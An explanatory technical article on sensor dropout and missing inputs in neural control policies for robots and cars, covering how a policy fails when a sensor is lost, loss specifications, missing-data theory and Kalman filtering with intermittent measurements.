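# Sensor dropout and missing modalities in multi-sensor learned control

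## What a learned controller does with several sensors, and what happens when one is lost

Neural networks now control many robots and some self-driving cars. Such a network takes readings from several sensors, such as cameras, laser scanners and the machine's own joint sensors, and outputs an action, such as a steering angle, an acceleration or a set of joint commands. Engineers call the function from inputs to actions a *policy*, and each kind of input a *modality*. Sensors fail in use when cables work loose, driver software crashes or mud covers a lens, and the policy has to keep acting on the remaining inputs. *Sensor dropout* is a training method that removes whole sensor inputs at random, and is meant to prepare the policy for such failures. The missing-modality problem is the wider question of how a policy behaves without an input it had in training, and how its builders can establish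 in advance that this behaviour is acceptable.

### The sensors

Each sensor measures a different physical quantity, so one can only partly replace another. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) describes the strengths and weaknesses of camera, lidar and radar, the three sensors that cars use to perceive the road. Robots also use *proprioception*, measurements of their own body.

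| Sensor | What it measures | Strong points | Weak points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Camera | Light and colour, as an image | Fine detail, signs and signals, low cost | Darkness, glare, fog; distance only by inference |
| Lidar | Distance, usually from the travel time of laser pulses | Precise 3D shape, by day or night | Fog, rain, snow, dirt on the window; no colour; high cost |
| Radar | Range, angle and speed, from reflected radio waves | Long range, darkness, bad weather | Coarse resolution, false echoes |
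| Inertial measurement unit | Acceleration and rotation of the machine | Needs no view of the surroundings | No information about other objects |
| Joint encoders and motor currents | Joint angles and the load on each motor | Contact and force, which images do not show | No information about objects out of reach |

A second sensor does not always protect against the loss of the first. The review *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025) rates both cameras and lidar as poor in heavy rain, fog, snow or dust, so one storm can degrade both. Some information also comes from only one sensor. In simulated driving tests, *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion* (2026) found that a car driving on lidar alone often ran red lights, because lidar does not measure the colour of a traffic light.

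### From sensor readings to an action

Liu, Siravuru and colleagues (2017), in *Learning End-to-end Multimodal Sensor Policies for Autonomous Navigation*, trained a policy for a simulated racing car whose layout is about as plain as these things get. It has three modalities: ten numbers on the car's own motion and position, a laser scan of 19 distances, and a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels. An *encoder*, a small network of its own, turns the image into a list of numbers called features. A second encoder does the same for the laser scan, and the ten motion numbers pass through unchanged. *Fusion* then combines the features of the different sensors, in this case by joining the three lists end to end. Two further layers mix the joined list, and out come two numbers, steering and acceleration. (The image supplies 87.9% of the joined list, so the sensors do not enter on equal terms.)

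Later designs differ mostly in the fusion step. Many car systems project camera and lidar features onto a shared top-down map of the road and combine them cell by cell. Recent robot policies convert every modality into tokens, short vectors that represent a patch of image or a piece of text, and compute how much weight to give each token when producing the action. *Targeted Modality Dropout for Real-Robot Manipulation Robust to Intermittent Vision Loss* (Shikada, Osamura and colleagues, 2026) uses a policy of this kind with 471 million parameters, which takes as input three camera views, a written instruction and the motor currents of two arms.

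Most such policies learn in one of two ways. In *imitation learning*, a person operates the robot by remote control while a computer records the sensor data and the commands. Supervised training then teaches the network to predict the person's command from the sensor data. Shikada and colleagues used 100 demonstrations for each task. In *reinforcement learning*, the policy acts without demonstrations, usually in a simulator, and receives a numerical reward after every step. Training shifts it towards actions that bring a higher total future reward.

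Both methods adjust the network based only on how it performs on the inputs that occur in training. If every sensor worked throughout training, the policy was never scored on what it would do without one.

### What the network receives when a stream stops

A network like the racing-car one has a fixed number of input slots. When a camera stops sending data, its slots remain, and the surrounding software has to either put new values in them or leave the old ones there.

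The most common choice is to replace a missing sensor's input with zeros. *Zero-filling* multiplies each sensor's input by its entry in a *mask*, a vector of ones and zeros that records which sensors are present, and runs the network unchanged. The network may instead receive the last frame repeatedly until the fault ends, because the buffer that holds the image never gets a new one. A broken link can also deliver noise. Networks that work on tokens can also leave out the missing sensor's tokens, so that they receive no input from it.

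What replaces a lost camera's image matters a good deal. In *Blackout vs. Freeze*, Suh, Han and colleagues (2026) tested two large robot policies, π0.5 and GR00T, on simulated table-top tasks with one camera overlooking the scene and another on the robot's wrist. Frozen images reduced success more than black ones. With both cameras working, the policies succeeded in about 95% and 99% of episodes in one of the three task suites. Across all three suites, replacing the scene camera's image with a black one reduced success to 28.9% for π0.5 and 51.6% for GR00T, while freezing it reduced success to between 5.8% and 9.3%. For the wrist camera, success fell to 13.1% and 12.2% with black images and to at most 3.6% with frozen ones.

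No substitute for a missing sensor input seems safe in general. *LIBERO-VPro* (2026) removed one of two camera views from six robot models and, depending on the run, replaced it with a constant image, a copy of the remaining view, or nothing. Average success fell from 92.5–98.8% to 10–29%.

When a lost sensor's readings are replaced with zeros, the effect depends on which sensor is lost. In *Simple Masked Training Strategies Yield Control Policies That Are Robust*, Peri, Pandit and colleagues (2024) zero-filled one body sensor at a time on a simulated walking figure. Losing the left foot's sensor did little harm to its walk, but on a given task the most harmful single loss left a score 5 to 20 times lower than the least harmful one. Zero-filling produced no usable policy for Cassie, a two-legged robot that is harder to balance.

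Part of the trouble is that zero can also be a real reading. In *Why Does Sensor Depth Fail Learned Manipulation Policies?*, Rasool, Pack and Ahmed (2026) worked with depth cameras, which measure the distance at each pixel but leave holes where the measurement fails. The policy receives each hole as a zero, which is also the reading for a surface touching the lens. It can tell the two apart only if it also receives the mask that marks missing readings. Peri and colleagues do this for body sensors by appending a one or a zero for each sensor to the readings.

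The filler can also do harm simply by being unfamiliar. When Rasool and colleagues gave a flat, uniform depth map to policies trained on complete depth, those policies succeeded at a cube-picking task 25 to 42 percentage points less often than policies that had never had depth. Both groups had the same colour images, so the loss of depth information cannot account for a gap of that size.

### Missing and degraded inputs

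A missing input has stopped arriving, while a *degraded input* still arrives but is wrong or incomplete. The fault catalogue of Possenti and colleagues includes both kinds. A crashed driver stops transmission and a faulty data link drops packets, whereas a cracked lens, ice on a lidar window or a misaligned sensor corrupts the data without stopping it. Late data also counts as degraded, for example when a radar processor falls behind and delivers a list of targets that have since moved.

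A timer can detect that a camera's stream has stopped, but not that the camera is delivering thirty washed-out frames a second on schedule. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, is investigating such a case and raised the inquiry to an engineering analysis in March 2026. According to its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), Tesla's camera-only driver assistance system was involved in nine incidents, one of them fatal, in conditions such as glare and airborne dust or mist. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect that its view was impaired, or alerted the driver only immediately before impact.

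A degraded input can also hurt performance more than a missing one. In the driving tests of *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion*, the design that fused camera and lidar with fixed equal weights performed worst when sensors were corrupted. It did worse than driving on either sensor alone because it averaged the bad stream into the good one.

Yet some kinds of degradation do much more harm than others. In simulations by Rasool and colleagues, missing depth readings hurt performance more than noisy ones. Complete depth data raised success by roughly ten percentage points, and most of that gain remained even with twenty times the real camera's measurement noise. The gain disappeared when depth readings were missing from about a sixth of the wrist image, which is how much the real camera loses at working distance.

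### A car with two sensors

An example small enough to do by hand shows why a policy that drives perfectly well can fail once a sensor has gone. A car is 0.4 m to one side of its lane centre. The camera measures the offset as 0.4, and so does the lidar. The policy multiplies each reading by a weight, adds the results and steers back towards the centre by half the sum:

steering = 0.5 × (camera weight × camera reading + lidar weight × lidar reading)

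Suppose training gives both sensors a weight of 0.5. With both working, the steering is 0.5 × (0.2 + 0.2) = 0.2. If the camera fails and the software fills in a zero, the steering becomes 0.5 × (0 + 0.2) = 0.1, half of what the car needs. A zero in this input means "exactly in the centre", so the controller is averaging a true reading with a false one.

Suppose instead that training has arrived at 1.5 for the camera and −0.5 for the lidar. With both sensors working, the steering is 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.2) = 0.2, the same as before. It is the same at every other offset too, because the two weights still add up to one. But without the camera, the steering is 0.5 × (0 − 0.2) = −0.1. The car steers away from the centre. (Without the lidar it would steer by 0.3, too sharply but in the right direction.)

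Tests with both sensors working cannot distinguish these two policies. Every pair of weights that adds up to one gives the same steering, and therefore the same training score and the same result in any such test. The training data determine the sum of the weights but not how it is split between the sensors, and what happens when a sensor drops out depends only on that split.

Real sensors never agree exactly, and the differences between them can lead training to a negative weight. Suppose the lidar's errors are twice as large as the camera's and closely correlated with them (a correlation of 0.875), perhaps because both sensors follow the same worn lane marking. The weights that minimise the error of the combined estimate are then exactly 1.5 for the camera and −0.5 for the lidar, because subtracting some of the noisier reading cancels part of the error the two share. Training could pick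 this dangerous split because it is the most accurate one while both sensors work.

Large networks can distribute their reliance across their inputs in many more ways. The result, as Liu and colleagues described it in 2017, is a car that navigates when all its sensors work but cannot navigate at all once one fails. Shikada and colleagues note that training sets a policy's reliance on each input only implicitly, and they measured the effect on a real two-armed robot. Their ordinary policy completed 14 of 30 trials with all inputs present. When they blanked all three cameras at a random 10% of the moments at which the policy computed its next batch of movements, it completed 2 of 30. Five trials per task are too few to draw firm conclusions about any one of the six tasks, but the overall fall from 14 to 2 is hard to attribute to chance.

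In *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?*, Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026) switched off the lidar in standard car-perception detectors that fuse it with cameras. Detection accuracy fell to 0.0 on the usual scale, even though every camera still worked. Modified versions of the same detectors reached up to 34.7 without lidar, so the images held plenty of usable information, but ordinary training had not produced a network that could work from them alone. Sensor dropout addresses this by making performance without a sensor part of the training score. Tests that blank one input at a time can measure how much a trained policy relies on that input.

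### Why one error changes every later input

The figures from Zhang and colleagues come from an *open-loop* test, in which the network processes recorded data and its outputs don't affect the next input. A deployed policy runs in a *closed loop*, where its action moves the car and the car's new position determines the next reading.

The table tracks this effect on the two-sensor car's offset from the centre line, assuming that a steering value of 0.2 brings the car 0.2 m closer to the centre by the next step. Offsets are in metres, with negative numbers for the far side of the line.

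| Step | Both sensors working | Camera zero-filled, weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Camera zero-filled, weights 1.5 and −0.5 | Camera frozen at 0.4, weights 0.5 and 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.63 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.78 | −0.06 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.98 | −0.15 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 1.22 | −0.21 |

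With equal weights and the camera input filled with zeros, the car still returns, but slowly. With the other weights, each wrong correction increases the offset, which makes the next wrong correction larger, and after five steps the offset is more than a metre.

An open-loop test could easily miss this. Recorded drives mostly stay close to the centre, and at an offset of 2 cm the two faulty policies differ from correct steering by 0.005 and 0.015. Both errors look negligible, and a tester couldn't tell from them that one car recovers while the other leaves its lane.

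With a frozen camera, the controller's first command is exactly right because the picture is still accurate. As the car moves, the picture keeps showing an offset of 0.4, so the car crosses the centre line and drifts until it settles 0.4 m out on the other side. Suh and colleagues recorded the same pattern in their robot arms. They compared the direction of each movement command with the command under intact cameras, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. With a frozen wrist camera, the typical value was 0.99 or higher over the first 20 steps, but between −0.10 and 0.07 by steps 50 to 79.

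How well a policy recovers depends partly on how it was trained. Demonstrations by a competent operator contain few large mistakes, so an imitation policy that drifts soon reaches situations it has no examples of, and its errors accumulate. Liu and colleagues cited this as a reason to prefer reinforcement learning, in which the policy is trained on the results of its own actions. That experience covers the loss of a sensor only if sensors also fail during training.

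## Specifying which sensor losses the controller must survive

Before engineers can train a policy for sensor failures, they have to decide which failures it should handle. A *loss specification* lists those decisions in writing. Without one, "robust to sensor loss" could mean that a car tolerates a dropped camera frame or that it can finish its journey with no lidar. Regulators also consider failures. A UN forum has approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* covers performance in failure situations as well as in normal driving.

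### The choices in a loss specification

A car with six cameras, five radars and one lidar has 12 data streams. There are 12 ways to lose one stream, 66 ways to lose two and 4,095 ways to lose at least one, which is too many to test. A practical list includes each single loss and the combinations with a plausible shared cause, such as the loss of three cameras on one power supply. Possenti and colleagues put interacting faults in a separate category because their joint effect can differ from the sum of their separate effects.

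Sensors also fail partially. The tests in *Resilient Sensor Fusion under Adverse Sensor Failures via Multi-Modal Expert Fusion* (2025) include a lidar with fewer beams, a lidar with a narrowed field of view and missing camera views. The gap between two detectors can depend on the severity tested. With the lidar's full field of view, the paper's own detector scored 71.2% and an older one scored 70.3%. With only the forward 60 degrees, they scored 44.0% and 35.0%.

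For duration, Possenti and colleagues follow ISO 26262, the safety standard for car electronics, which separates permanent, intermittent and transient faults. A failure rate alone does not settle how long outages last. Suppose a camera delivers ten frames a second and 10% of them are missing. If each frame fails independently, the chance that an outage, once begun, lasts a full second is one in a billion. If instead a dead stream has a one-in-ten chance of returning at each frame, the overall share of missing frames can still be 10%, but 39% of outages last a second or more. On a motorway a car covers about 30 metres in that second. (For long enough outages no policy could cope, and engineers can often calculate that limit in advance.)

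It matters whether a sensor loss is sudden or gradual, because a gradual loss leaves time to slow down but has no clear starting moment for a timer to detect. *Availability-aware Sensor Fusion via Unified Canonical Space* (2025) shows a recording in which snow had built up on a lidar and blocked its forward measurements, although there were vehicles ahead. A lidar in that state can keep delivering points from other directions, so its stream still appears active.

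A loss is *announced* if the policy receives a signal that the sensor is out, such as a mask, and *silent* if it does not. Frozen images and zero-filling without a mask are silent losses. Many faults are silent until a monitor detects them and announced afterwards, so the specification needs a maximum delay between the start of a fault and its announcement.

The last thing to specify is whether the cause of the loss also makes the task harder. A loose cable doesn't change the road, but snow both blocks the lidar and lengthens the braking distance. NHTSA found that in some of the low-visibility Tesla crashes, the system had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. According to Tesla's analysis, an updated detector of impaired vision might have affected three of the nine incidents. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) notes that fog degrades cameras and lidar before radar,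 so a fog entry should disable the cameras and lidar together and leave the radar running.

A specification might contain entries like these:

| Loss | Inputs affected | Duration | Onset | Announced? | Harder task? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loose cable | One camera | Under a second, repeatedly | Sudden | After a time limit | No |
| Crashed lidar driver | Whole lidar | Until restart | Sudden | After a time limit | No |
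| Frozen wrist camera | One camera | Until restart | Sudden | No | No |
| Snow on the lidar window | Forward part of the lidar | Until someone cleans it | Gradual | No | Yes, slippery road |
| Low sun | Forward cameras | Seconds to minutes | Either | No | Yes, it dazzles other drivers too |
| Dense fog | Cameras and lidar | Minutes to hours | Gradual | In part | Yes, hazards appear late |

### States, observations and beliefs

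The last column has consequences that are easier to see in mathematical form. The standard model for acting step by step without a full view of the world is the *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. It consists of:

- a set of states, which describe the world completely, and a set of actions;
- a transition function T(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′;
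- a reward for each state and action, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less;
- an observation function O(z | s), the probability of observing z in state s;
- a probability distribution over the starting state.

Because the policy never sees the state itself, it has to act on a *belief*, the probability of each state given everything observed and done so far. Updating a belief takes two steps. The transition function turns the old belief b into a prediction p(s′) = Σ b(s) T(s′ | s, a), where the sum runs over all old states s. Bayes' rule then weighs each predicted state by how well it explains the new observation:

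new belief in s′ = O(z | s′) p(s′) / Σ O(z | x) p(x)

The sum in the denominator runs over all states x and makes the new probabilities add up to one. The best policy earns the highest expected total discounted reward. No algorithm can find it for every POMDP, so solvers look for a policy whose expected reward is within a small margin ε of the best. Most trained networks do not compute a belief explicitly, though a network with memory can learn something that serves the same purpose.

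*Missingness-MDPs* (Wendland, Zubia and colleagues, 2026) defines a special case for missing inputs. The state consists of separate features, such as a position and a speed, and at every step the policy either sees a feature exactly or receives ⊥ in its place. A *missingness function* M replaces O and gives the probability, in each state, of each pattern of seen and missing features.

The definition leaves out degraded inputs and unannounced losses, both of which a loss specification may include. It excludes degraded inputs because every visible value is correct, and it excludes unannounced losses, such as a frozen camera, because the symbol ⊥ is always visible. Modeling outages that last requires an extra state feature, such as "the lidar driver has crashed", because M depends only on the current state.

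### Three types of missingness

Donald Rubin sorted missing data into three types in 1976. Mohan and Pearl (2018), in *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data*, restate these types in terms of what causes a value to go missing, and Wendland and colleagues apply them to missingness functions.

Data are *missing completely at random* if the probability of each pattern of losses is the same in every state. For example, a faulty connector might interrupt one camera frame in a hundred, whatever the robot is doing.

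Data are *missing at random* if the probability of a loss depends only on values that the policy sees at that moment. (Several statisticians have complained about the name, since the losses are random only once those values are fixed.) Suppose a robot arm's wrist-camera cable tends to pull loose when the arm stretches out. Outages are far more common in some postures than in others, but the joint encoders always report the posture. Wendland and colleagues call this the simple version, because the joint angles never go missing. In the general version, the probability may also depend on features that sometimes go missing, but only when those features are visible.

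Everything else is *missing not at random*, meaning the probability of losing a reading depends on something the policy cannot see. A lidar failure in fog is an example if no other sensor measures the fog. A value is *self-censoring* if it affects its own chance of going missing. Many depth cameras, for instance, return nothing for surfaces closer than their minimum range, so the shortest distances go missing. A robot that filled these gaps with an average distance would treat a surface as far away just as its gripper was about to hit it.

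The type of missingness depends on the sensor that fails and on what else the policy receives. If the policy also receives readings from a reliable fog sensor, lidar losses in fog are missing at random. Likewise, when the lidar driver crashes, the lost data are missing at random only if the policy always receives a flag reporting the crash.

### Updating a belief and planning ahead

Suppose the arm's camera fails with probability 0.5 when the arm is stretched out and 0.01 when it is folded. The arm is looking for a part that is equally likely to lie in the left or the right tray. It stretches out, and the image goes missing. The encoders have already reported the posture, so the probability of a missing image is 0.5 wherever the part lies, and Bayes' rule gives

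belief in the left tray = 0.5 × 0.5 / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5

The belief is unchanged, and it would also be unchanged with a failure probability of 0.3 or 0.9, because the same number multiplies every term in the numerator and denominator. Wendland and colleagues prove this for all data that are missing at random or completely at random. For any given observation, M takes one value in all states compatible with that observation and zero in the rest, so it cancels, and a robot can keep its belief correct without knowing how often its sensors fail.

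Wang, He and Tan (2019), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning in POMDPs with Incomplete and Noisy Observations*, had derived the same cancellation for continuous, noisy readings and built a controller on it. The controller predicts the next state with a learned model, corrects the prediction with whichever readings arrive, and passes the resulting belief to the policy. They tested it on eight simulated tasks, most of them walking or swimming machines, in which each reading went missing with a probability of up to 0.3. Repeating the last value worked poorly as more readings went missing. The belief-based controller did much better overall and outperformed networks with memory that had ten times as much training. No method balanced a double pendulum at high loss rates. Each reading's losses were independent from step to step, so the tests do not cover long outages.

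Planning requires the failure rates in a loss specification, even when they are irrelevant to interpreting past observations, because the controller must choose an action before it knows whether the camera will work. For example, the arm may be able to look into the trays either stretched out, which is quick, or folded, which is slow. The better choice depends on whether half of the quick looks will fail or only one in a hundred. The probability of each future observation z is Σ M(z | s′) p(s′), which has no denominator, so M cannot cancel.

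### A missing lidar as evidence of fog

When data are missing not at random, the cancellation fails, and the absence of a reading is itself evidence. Suppose fog has a probability of 0.1, and the lidar is missing with probability 0.5 in fog and 0.01 in clear air. If the lidar goes missing, the probability of fog becomes

0.1 × 0.5 / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.01) = 0.05 / 0.059 ≈ 0.85

A working lidar is weaker evidence against fog than a lost lidar is for it, and lowers the probability of fog from 0.1 to about 0.05. A car that slows down whenever fog is more likely than not should slow down as soon as its lidar drops out, however well it can use its other sensors.

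Sensor dropout usually removes inputs regardless of the scene. *MambaFusion* (2026), a camera-and-lidar detector for cars, uses a fixed removal probability of 0.15. The lidar is then missing equally often in fog and in clear air, so its absence leaves the probability of fog at 0.1. A policy trained this way learns that a missing sensor carries no information about the world, so it would not slow down when the lidar is missing.

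Including real fog losses in the training data helps only partly if the policy cannot distinguish them from artificial removals. With both in the data, the lidar is missing in 57.5% of foggy moments and 15.9% of clear ones, and its absence raises the probability of fog to 0.29. Engineers could strengthen the link between a missing lidar and fog by removing the lidar more often in foggy scenes, but that would tie the policy to particular failure rates, which can change. If worn connectors raised the clear-air rate from 0.01 to 0.1, the probability of fog given a missing lidar would be only about 0.36, and a policy trained on the old rates would brake too readily. Removing the lidar regardless of the scene at least avoids teaching a false link. The choice matters most when the other sensors leave the fog in doubt, since a camera that clearly shows fog already provides the same information.

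### Which missingness functions engineers can learn from data

Engineers rarely know the failure rates in advance and have to estimate them from logs. For data that are missing completely at random, or at random in the simple sense, this is a matter of counting. In the robot-arm example, the estimate for the stretched posture is the share of stretched-out moments in which the image was missing. Wendland and colleagues prove that, with enough data, all such estimates come within any chosen margin ε of the truth with any chosen probability δ below one. Their proof relies on a standard bound for a single probability, which requires at least

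n = ln(2 / (1 − δ)) / (2ε²)

independent samples. A margin of 0.01 at 95% confidence takes about 18,000. That is still too coarse for the clear-air lidar rate of 0.01, since the estimate could be anywhere from 0 to 0.02. A margin of 0.001 takes 1.8 million. Tighter bounds exist, but the frames within one long outage are not independent samples, so a log of a million frames may contain far fewer usable ones.

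A second algorithm by Wendland and colleagues can learn some not-at-random functions under three conditions: losing one feature does not change the chance of losing another, a feature's value does not affect its own chance of being lost, and every feature is visible at least some of the time in every state. Two sensors that share a fuse violate the first condition because a blown fuse disables both.

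Nabi, Bhattacharya and Shpitser (2020), in *Full Law Identification in Graphical Models of Missing Data*, studied models that represent causes as arrows between variables. They proved that, if every pattern of losses has some chance of occurring, the data determine the whole distribution, missingness included, if and only if the model contains no self-censoring and no "colluder". A colluder arises when a hidden value and its own absence both affect a further loss. For example, heavy rain might knock out the lidar, and a failing rain sensor might too, through a shared fuse. Nobody can then learn from the log how rain affects the lidar while the rain sensor is out, because the rain was not recorded. A shared fuse alone does not create a colluder, so it need not make learning impossible. Nabi and colleagues' condition allows some dependence between losses that the algorithm of Wendland and colleagues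 excludes.

The depth camera shows why self-censoring is a problem. Suppose its log contains 60% far readings, 10% near readings and 30% gaps. Two very different situations would produce it:

| | Situation A | Situation B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of time the surface is near | 40% | 10% |
| Near readings that go missing | 75% | None |
| Far readings that go missing | None | 33% |
| Resulting log (far, near, missing) | 60%, 10%, 30% | 60%, 10%, 30% |

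A gap always means a near surface in situation A and a far one in situation B. A longer log would repeat the same percentages, so it would not help tell the two situations apart. Mohan and Pearl give the example of a survey in which the very rich and the very poor hide their income, so even infinitely many answers would not reveal the true distribution.

A second sensor can sometimes resolve the ambiguity, by a method that Mohan and Pearl describe. Suppose the gripper also has a simple proximity switch that always works. The moments with a depth reading can be used to measure how often the switch fires at each distance, for example 80% of the time near a surface and 10% of the time far from one. If it fires in 38% of all moments, the surface must be near for (0.38 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 40% of the time, which is situation A. In situation B the switch would fire in only 17% of moments.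 The method works only if the switch responds differently to near and far surfaces and if, at a given distance, its response doesn't depend on whether the depth reading is missing. Knowledge of how the world behaves could also help resolve the ambiguity. Wendland and colleagues assume that the transition function is known exactly, but their algorithms estimate missingness from counts alone, without using that function.

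### Testing the theory on a patient and a predator

Wendland and colleagues tested their algorithms in two small simulated environments. In *ICU*, a doctor treats an infected patient and at each step can wait, give antibiotics or order a test. The temperature is always visible, but the heart rate and the severity of the infection can go missing. In one version, the test's chance of revealing the severity depends on the temperature (missing at random). In another it depends on the heart rate (missing not at random, but learnable), and in a third it also depends on the severity itself (self-censoring). In *Predator*, a hunter chases prey across a grid. The chance of seeing the prey is constant in one version, and in another it is higher from the mountains than from the plains. In a third, the prey can hide in jungle, so its position affects whether the hunter can see it.

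The researchers used random actions to collect datasets of 10 to 10 million observations, with 20 independent datasets of each size. They estimated the missingness function from each dataset and gave the estimate to a standard POMDP solver. They scored the results on a scale where 1 is the policy the solver computed from the true missingness function and 0 is the policy it computed by assuming that every feature goes missing independently half the time. Scene-independent removal at a rate of 0.5 would teach that same pattern.

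The policies approached a score of 1 when they had enough data and the right assumption about the type of missingness. When the prey's visibility was constant, the algorithm for data missing completely at random learned the function within 100 observations, while the more general algorithm for data missing at random needed considerably more. The algorithm that assumes independent losses still had large errors in every version of *Predator*, because the prey's two coordinates always go missing together.

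Two established methods, PPO and POMCP, did much worse in both environments. The researchers trained PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, both with and without a memory of the last 148 steps. POMCP, a planner that searches ahead by simulation, even received the true belief whenever its own broke down. Both methods found the optimal policy when no data was missing, so the missing data caused their poor results. But the comparison is uneven, because the solver had the exact transition function and the other two could only sample from a simulator. The environments also have at most 1,765 reachable states, far fewer than a car that steers by camera images would encounter.

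In the self-censoring version of *ICU*, the algorithm that assumes independent losses got the important parts of the function right, and its policy was close to optimal. In the self-censoring version of *Predator*, where the prey could hide in the jungle, none of the three algorithms produced a policy noticeably better than the one that assumed random losses half the time, even with the largest datasets.

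## Calculating what is still possible without the sensor

A policy acts only on its current inputs and what it has stored about the past, so it behaves identically in any two situations that produce the same remaining readings after the same history, however it was trained. Suppose a car has lost its camera at a junction where the light is red 40% of the time, and nothing in the lidar data or the recent past indicates the colour. A policy that always drives on is right 60% of the time, one that always stops is right 40% of the time, and any mixture falls in between, so more training data cannot raise accuracy above 60%. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026) make the same point about robot arms in *Learning to Act under Visual Interruptions with Vision-Language-Action Models*: training with cameras missing enables a policy to keep acting, but does not recover what those cameras would have shown.

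The best performance possible without a sensor depends on all the remaining information, including readings from before the failure. If a camera fails at a traffic light, lidar can still detect cross traffic moving through the junction, which makes a red light likely, and the last camera image probably still shows the right colour. Engineers should estimate this limit before training, because they need it to interpret their results. If a policy succeeds in 60% of trials without its camera, better training can raise that rate only if the limit is above 60%. Otherwise, the options are to add another sensor, make the task easier or have the system stop safely.

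### How an error grows without measurements

The limit has an exact formula when the system is linear and its disturbances follow a normal distribution. Take a weight balanced on top of a rod, and let x be its sideways distance from the balance point. At every step,

next x = a × x + disturbance

The formula leaves out the controller's own commands because the controller can subtract their known effect. If a is greater than one, a small deviation grows by itself, as when the rod starts to fall. For a one-metre rod, a = 1.2 corresponds to time steps of about 58 milliseconds.

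A *Kalman filter* predicts x from its previous estimate and corrects the prediction with a measurement, giving more weight to whichever has the smaller variance. No other estimator has a lower mean squared error for such a system. *Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations* (Sinopoli, Schenato and colleagues, 2004) studies what happens when each measurement arrives with probability p, independently of the others.

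Let P be the variance of the estimate's error, Q the variance of the disturbance and R the variance of the measurement noise. At each step:

- If no measurement arrives, P becomes a²P + Q.
- If a measurement arrives, P becomes 1 / (1/(a²P + Q) + 1/R), which is always less than R.

One measurement therefore brings the variance back below a fixed level, however large it had become, and what matters is the number of steps since the last one. Censi (2009), in *Geometric remarks on Kalman filtering with intermittent observations*, builds a short proof on this. If the variance just after a measurement is W, then after j blind steps it is

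a²ʲW + Q(a²ʲ − 1) / (a² − 1)

The probability that exactly j steps have passed since the last measurement is p(1 − p)ʲ. Multiplying the two and adding over all j gives the average variance. The part that comes from W is

pW × (1 + a²(1 − p) + [a²(1 − p)]² + …)

This sum is finite only if a²(1 − p) is less than one, which means

p > 1 − 1/a²

The part that comes from Q leads to the same condition. W varies somewhat from one measurement to the next, but it stays between two constants, so the condition still holds. For a = 1.2, more than about 31% of the measurements must arrive. The condition does not depend on R, so a more accurate sensor makes the errors smaller but does not lower the share of measurements that must arrive. If a is less than one, errors shrink by themselves, and the average stays finite even with no measurements.

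### Random gaps and long blackouts

The threshold applies to gaps scattered over a long run. For a single blackout, the formula for j blind steps is more useful. With a = 1.2, ten blind steps multiply the initial error by 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2, and new disturbances add to that. The table gives the typical error (the standard deviation) in centimetres, for an initial error of 1 cm and a disturbance of 1 cm at every step.

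| Blind steps | a = 0.9 | a = 1.0 | a = 1.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 1.9 | 2.4 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 3.3 | 11.1 |
| 20 | 2.3 | 4.6 | 69.3 |

Suppose a balancing robot can recover from an error of at most 5 cm. With a = 1.2, the typical error is 4.2 cm after five blind steps and 5.2 cm after six, so the robot can go without the sensor for about a third of a second. If the loss specification requires it to stay upright through a longer outage, no training will meet that requirement without another sensor.

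As with the missing camera frames in the loss specification, clustering strongly affects how often long gaps occur. With 10% of measurements missing, a six-step gap occurs about once every 18 hours if the losses are independent, but about every ten seconds if a stream that has dropped out has a one-in-ten chance of returning at each step.

Clustered dropouts also change the threshold. The probability that a gap continues for another step replaces 1 − p in the sum, so the mean squared error stays finite only if the probability of recovery per step exceeds 1 − 1/a². If that probability is 0.1, well below the threshold of 0.31, the error grows without limit even though 90% of the measurements arrive.

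The threshold also depends on which average error is used. Censi shows that the mean absolute error stays finite whenever p exceeds 1 − 1/a, which is only about 0.17 for a = 1.2. At p = 0.25, the mean squared error is therefore infinite but the mean absolute error is finite. The filter is at most two steps past its last measurement more than half the time, but 5.6% of the time it has gone ten steps or more without one, and these long gaps make the mean squared error infinite. Kar, Sinopoli and Moura (2009), in *Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations*, proved that under standard conditions the error variance settles into a stable distribution at any arrival rate above zero, although below the threshold that distribution may have no finite mean.

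The builders of a robot that can fall over need the probability that a gap in measurements will last longer than the robot can stay upright without them. Neither average is quite the right quantity, because a measurement that arrives after a fall corrects the estimate but does not put the robot back on its feet.

### Systems with several variables

A real machine has many state variables, so a matrix replaces the factor a. Its eigenvalues are the factors by which the state grows or shrinks along particular directions. Sinopoli and colleagues proved that a sharp threshold still exists if the sensors can detect every unstable motion. This threshold is at least 1 − 1/α², where α is the size of the largest eigenvalue. They also derived an upper bound, which has to be computed numerically. The two bounds coincide if a single set of measurements determines the whole state, or if only one direction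 is unstable.

Mo and Sinopoli (2010), in *Towards Finding the Critical Value for Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations*, showed that the lower bound is the exact threshold for most other systems too. Their result covers matrices that can be diagonalised. The exceptions arise when several unstable directions grow at the same rate and one set of measurements cannot separate them.

In one of Mo and Sinopoli's examples, two quantities double in size at every step, the second also changes sign each time, and the sensor measures only their sum. Measurements at even steps then depend on the sum of the two starting values, and measurements at odd steps depend on their difference. The filter needs both, so a long run of missing odd-step measurements is harmful even if every even-step measurement arrives. The simple formula gives a threshold of 75%, but their exact formula gives 93.75%.

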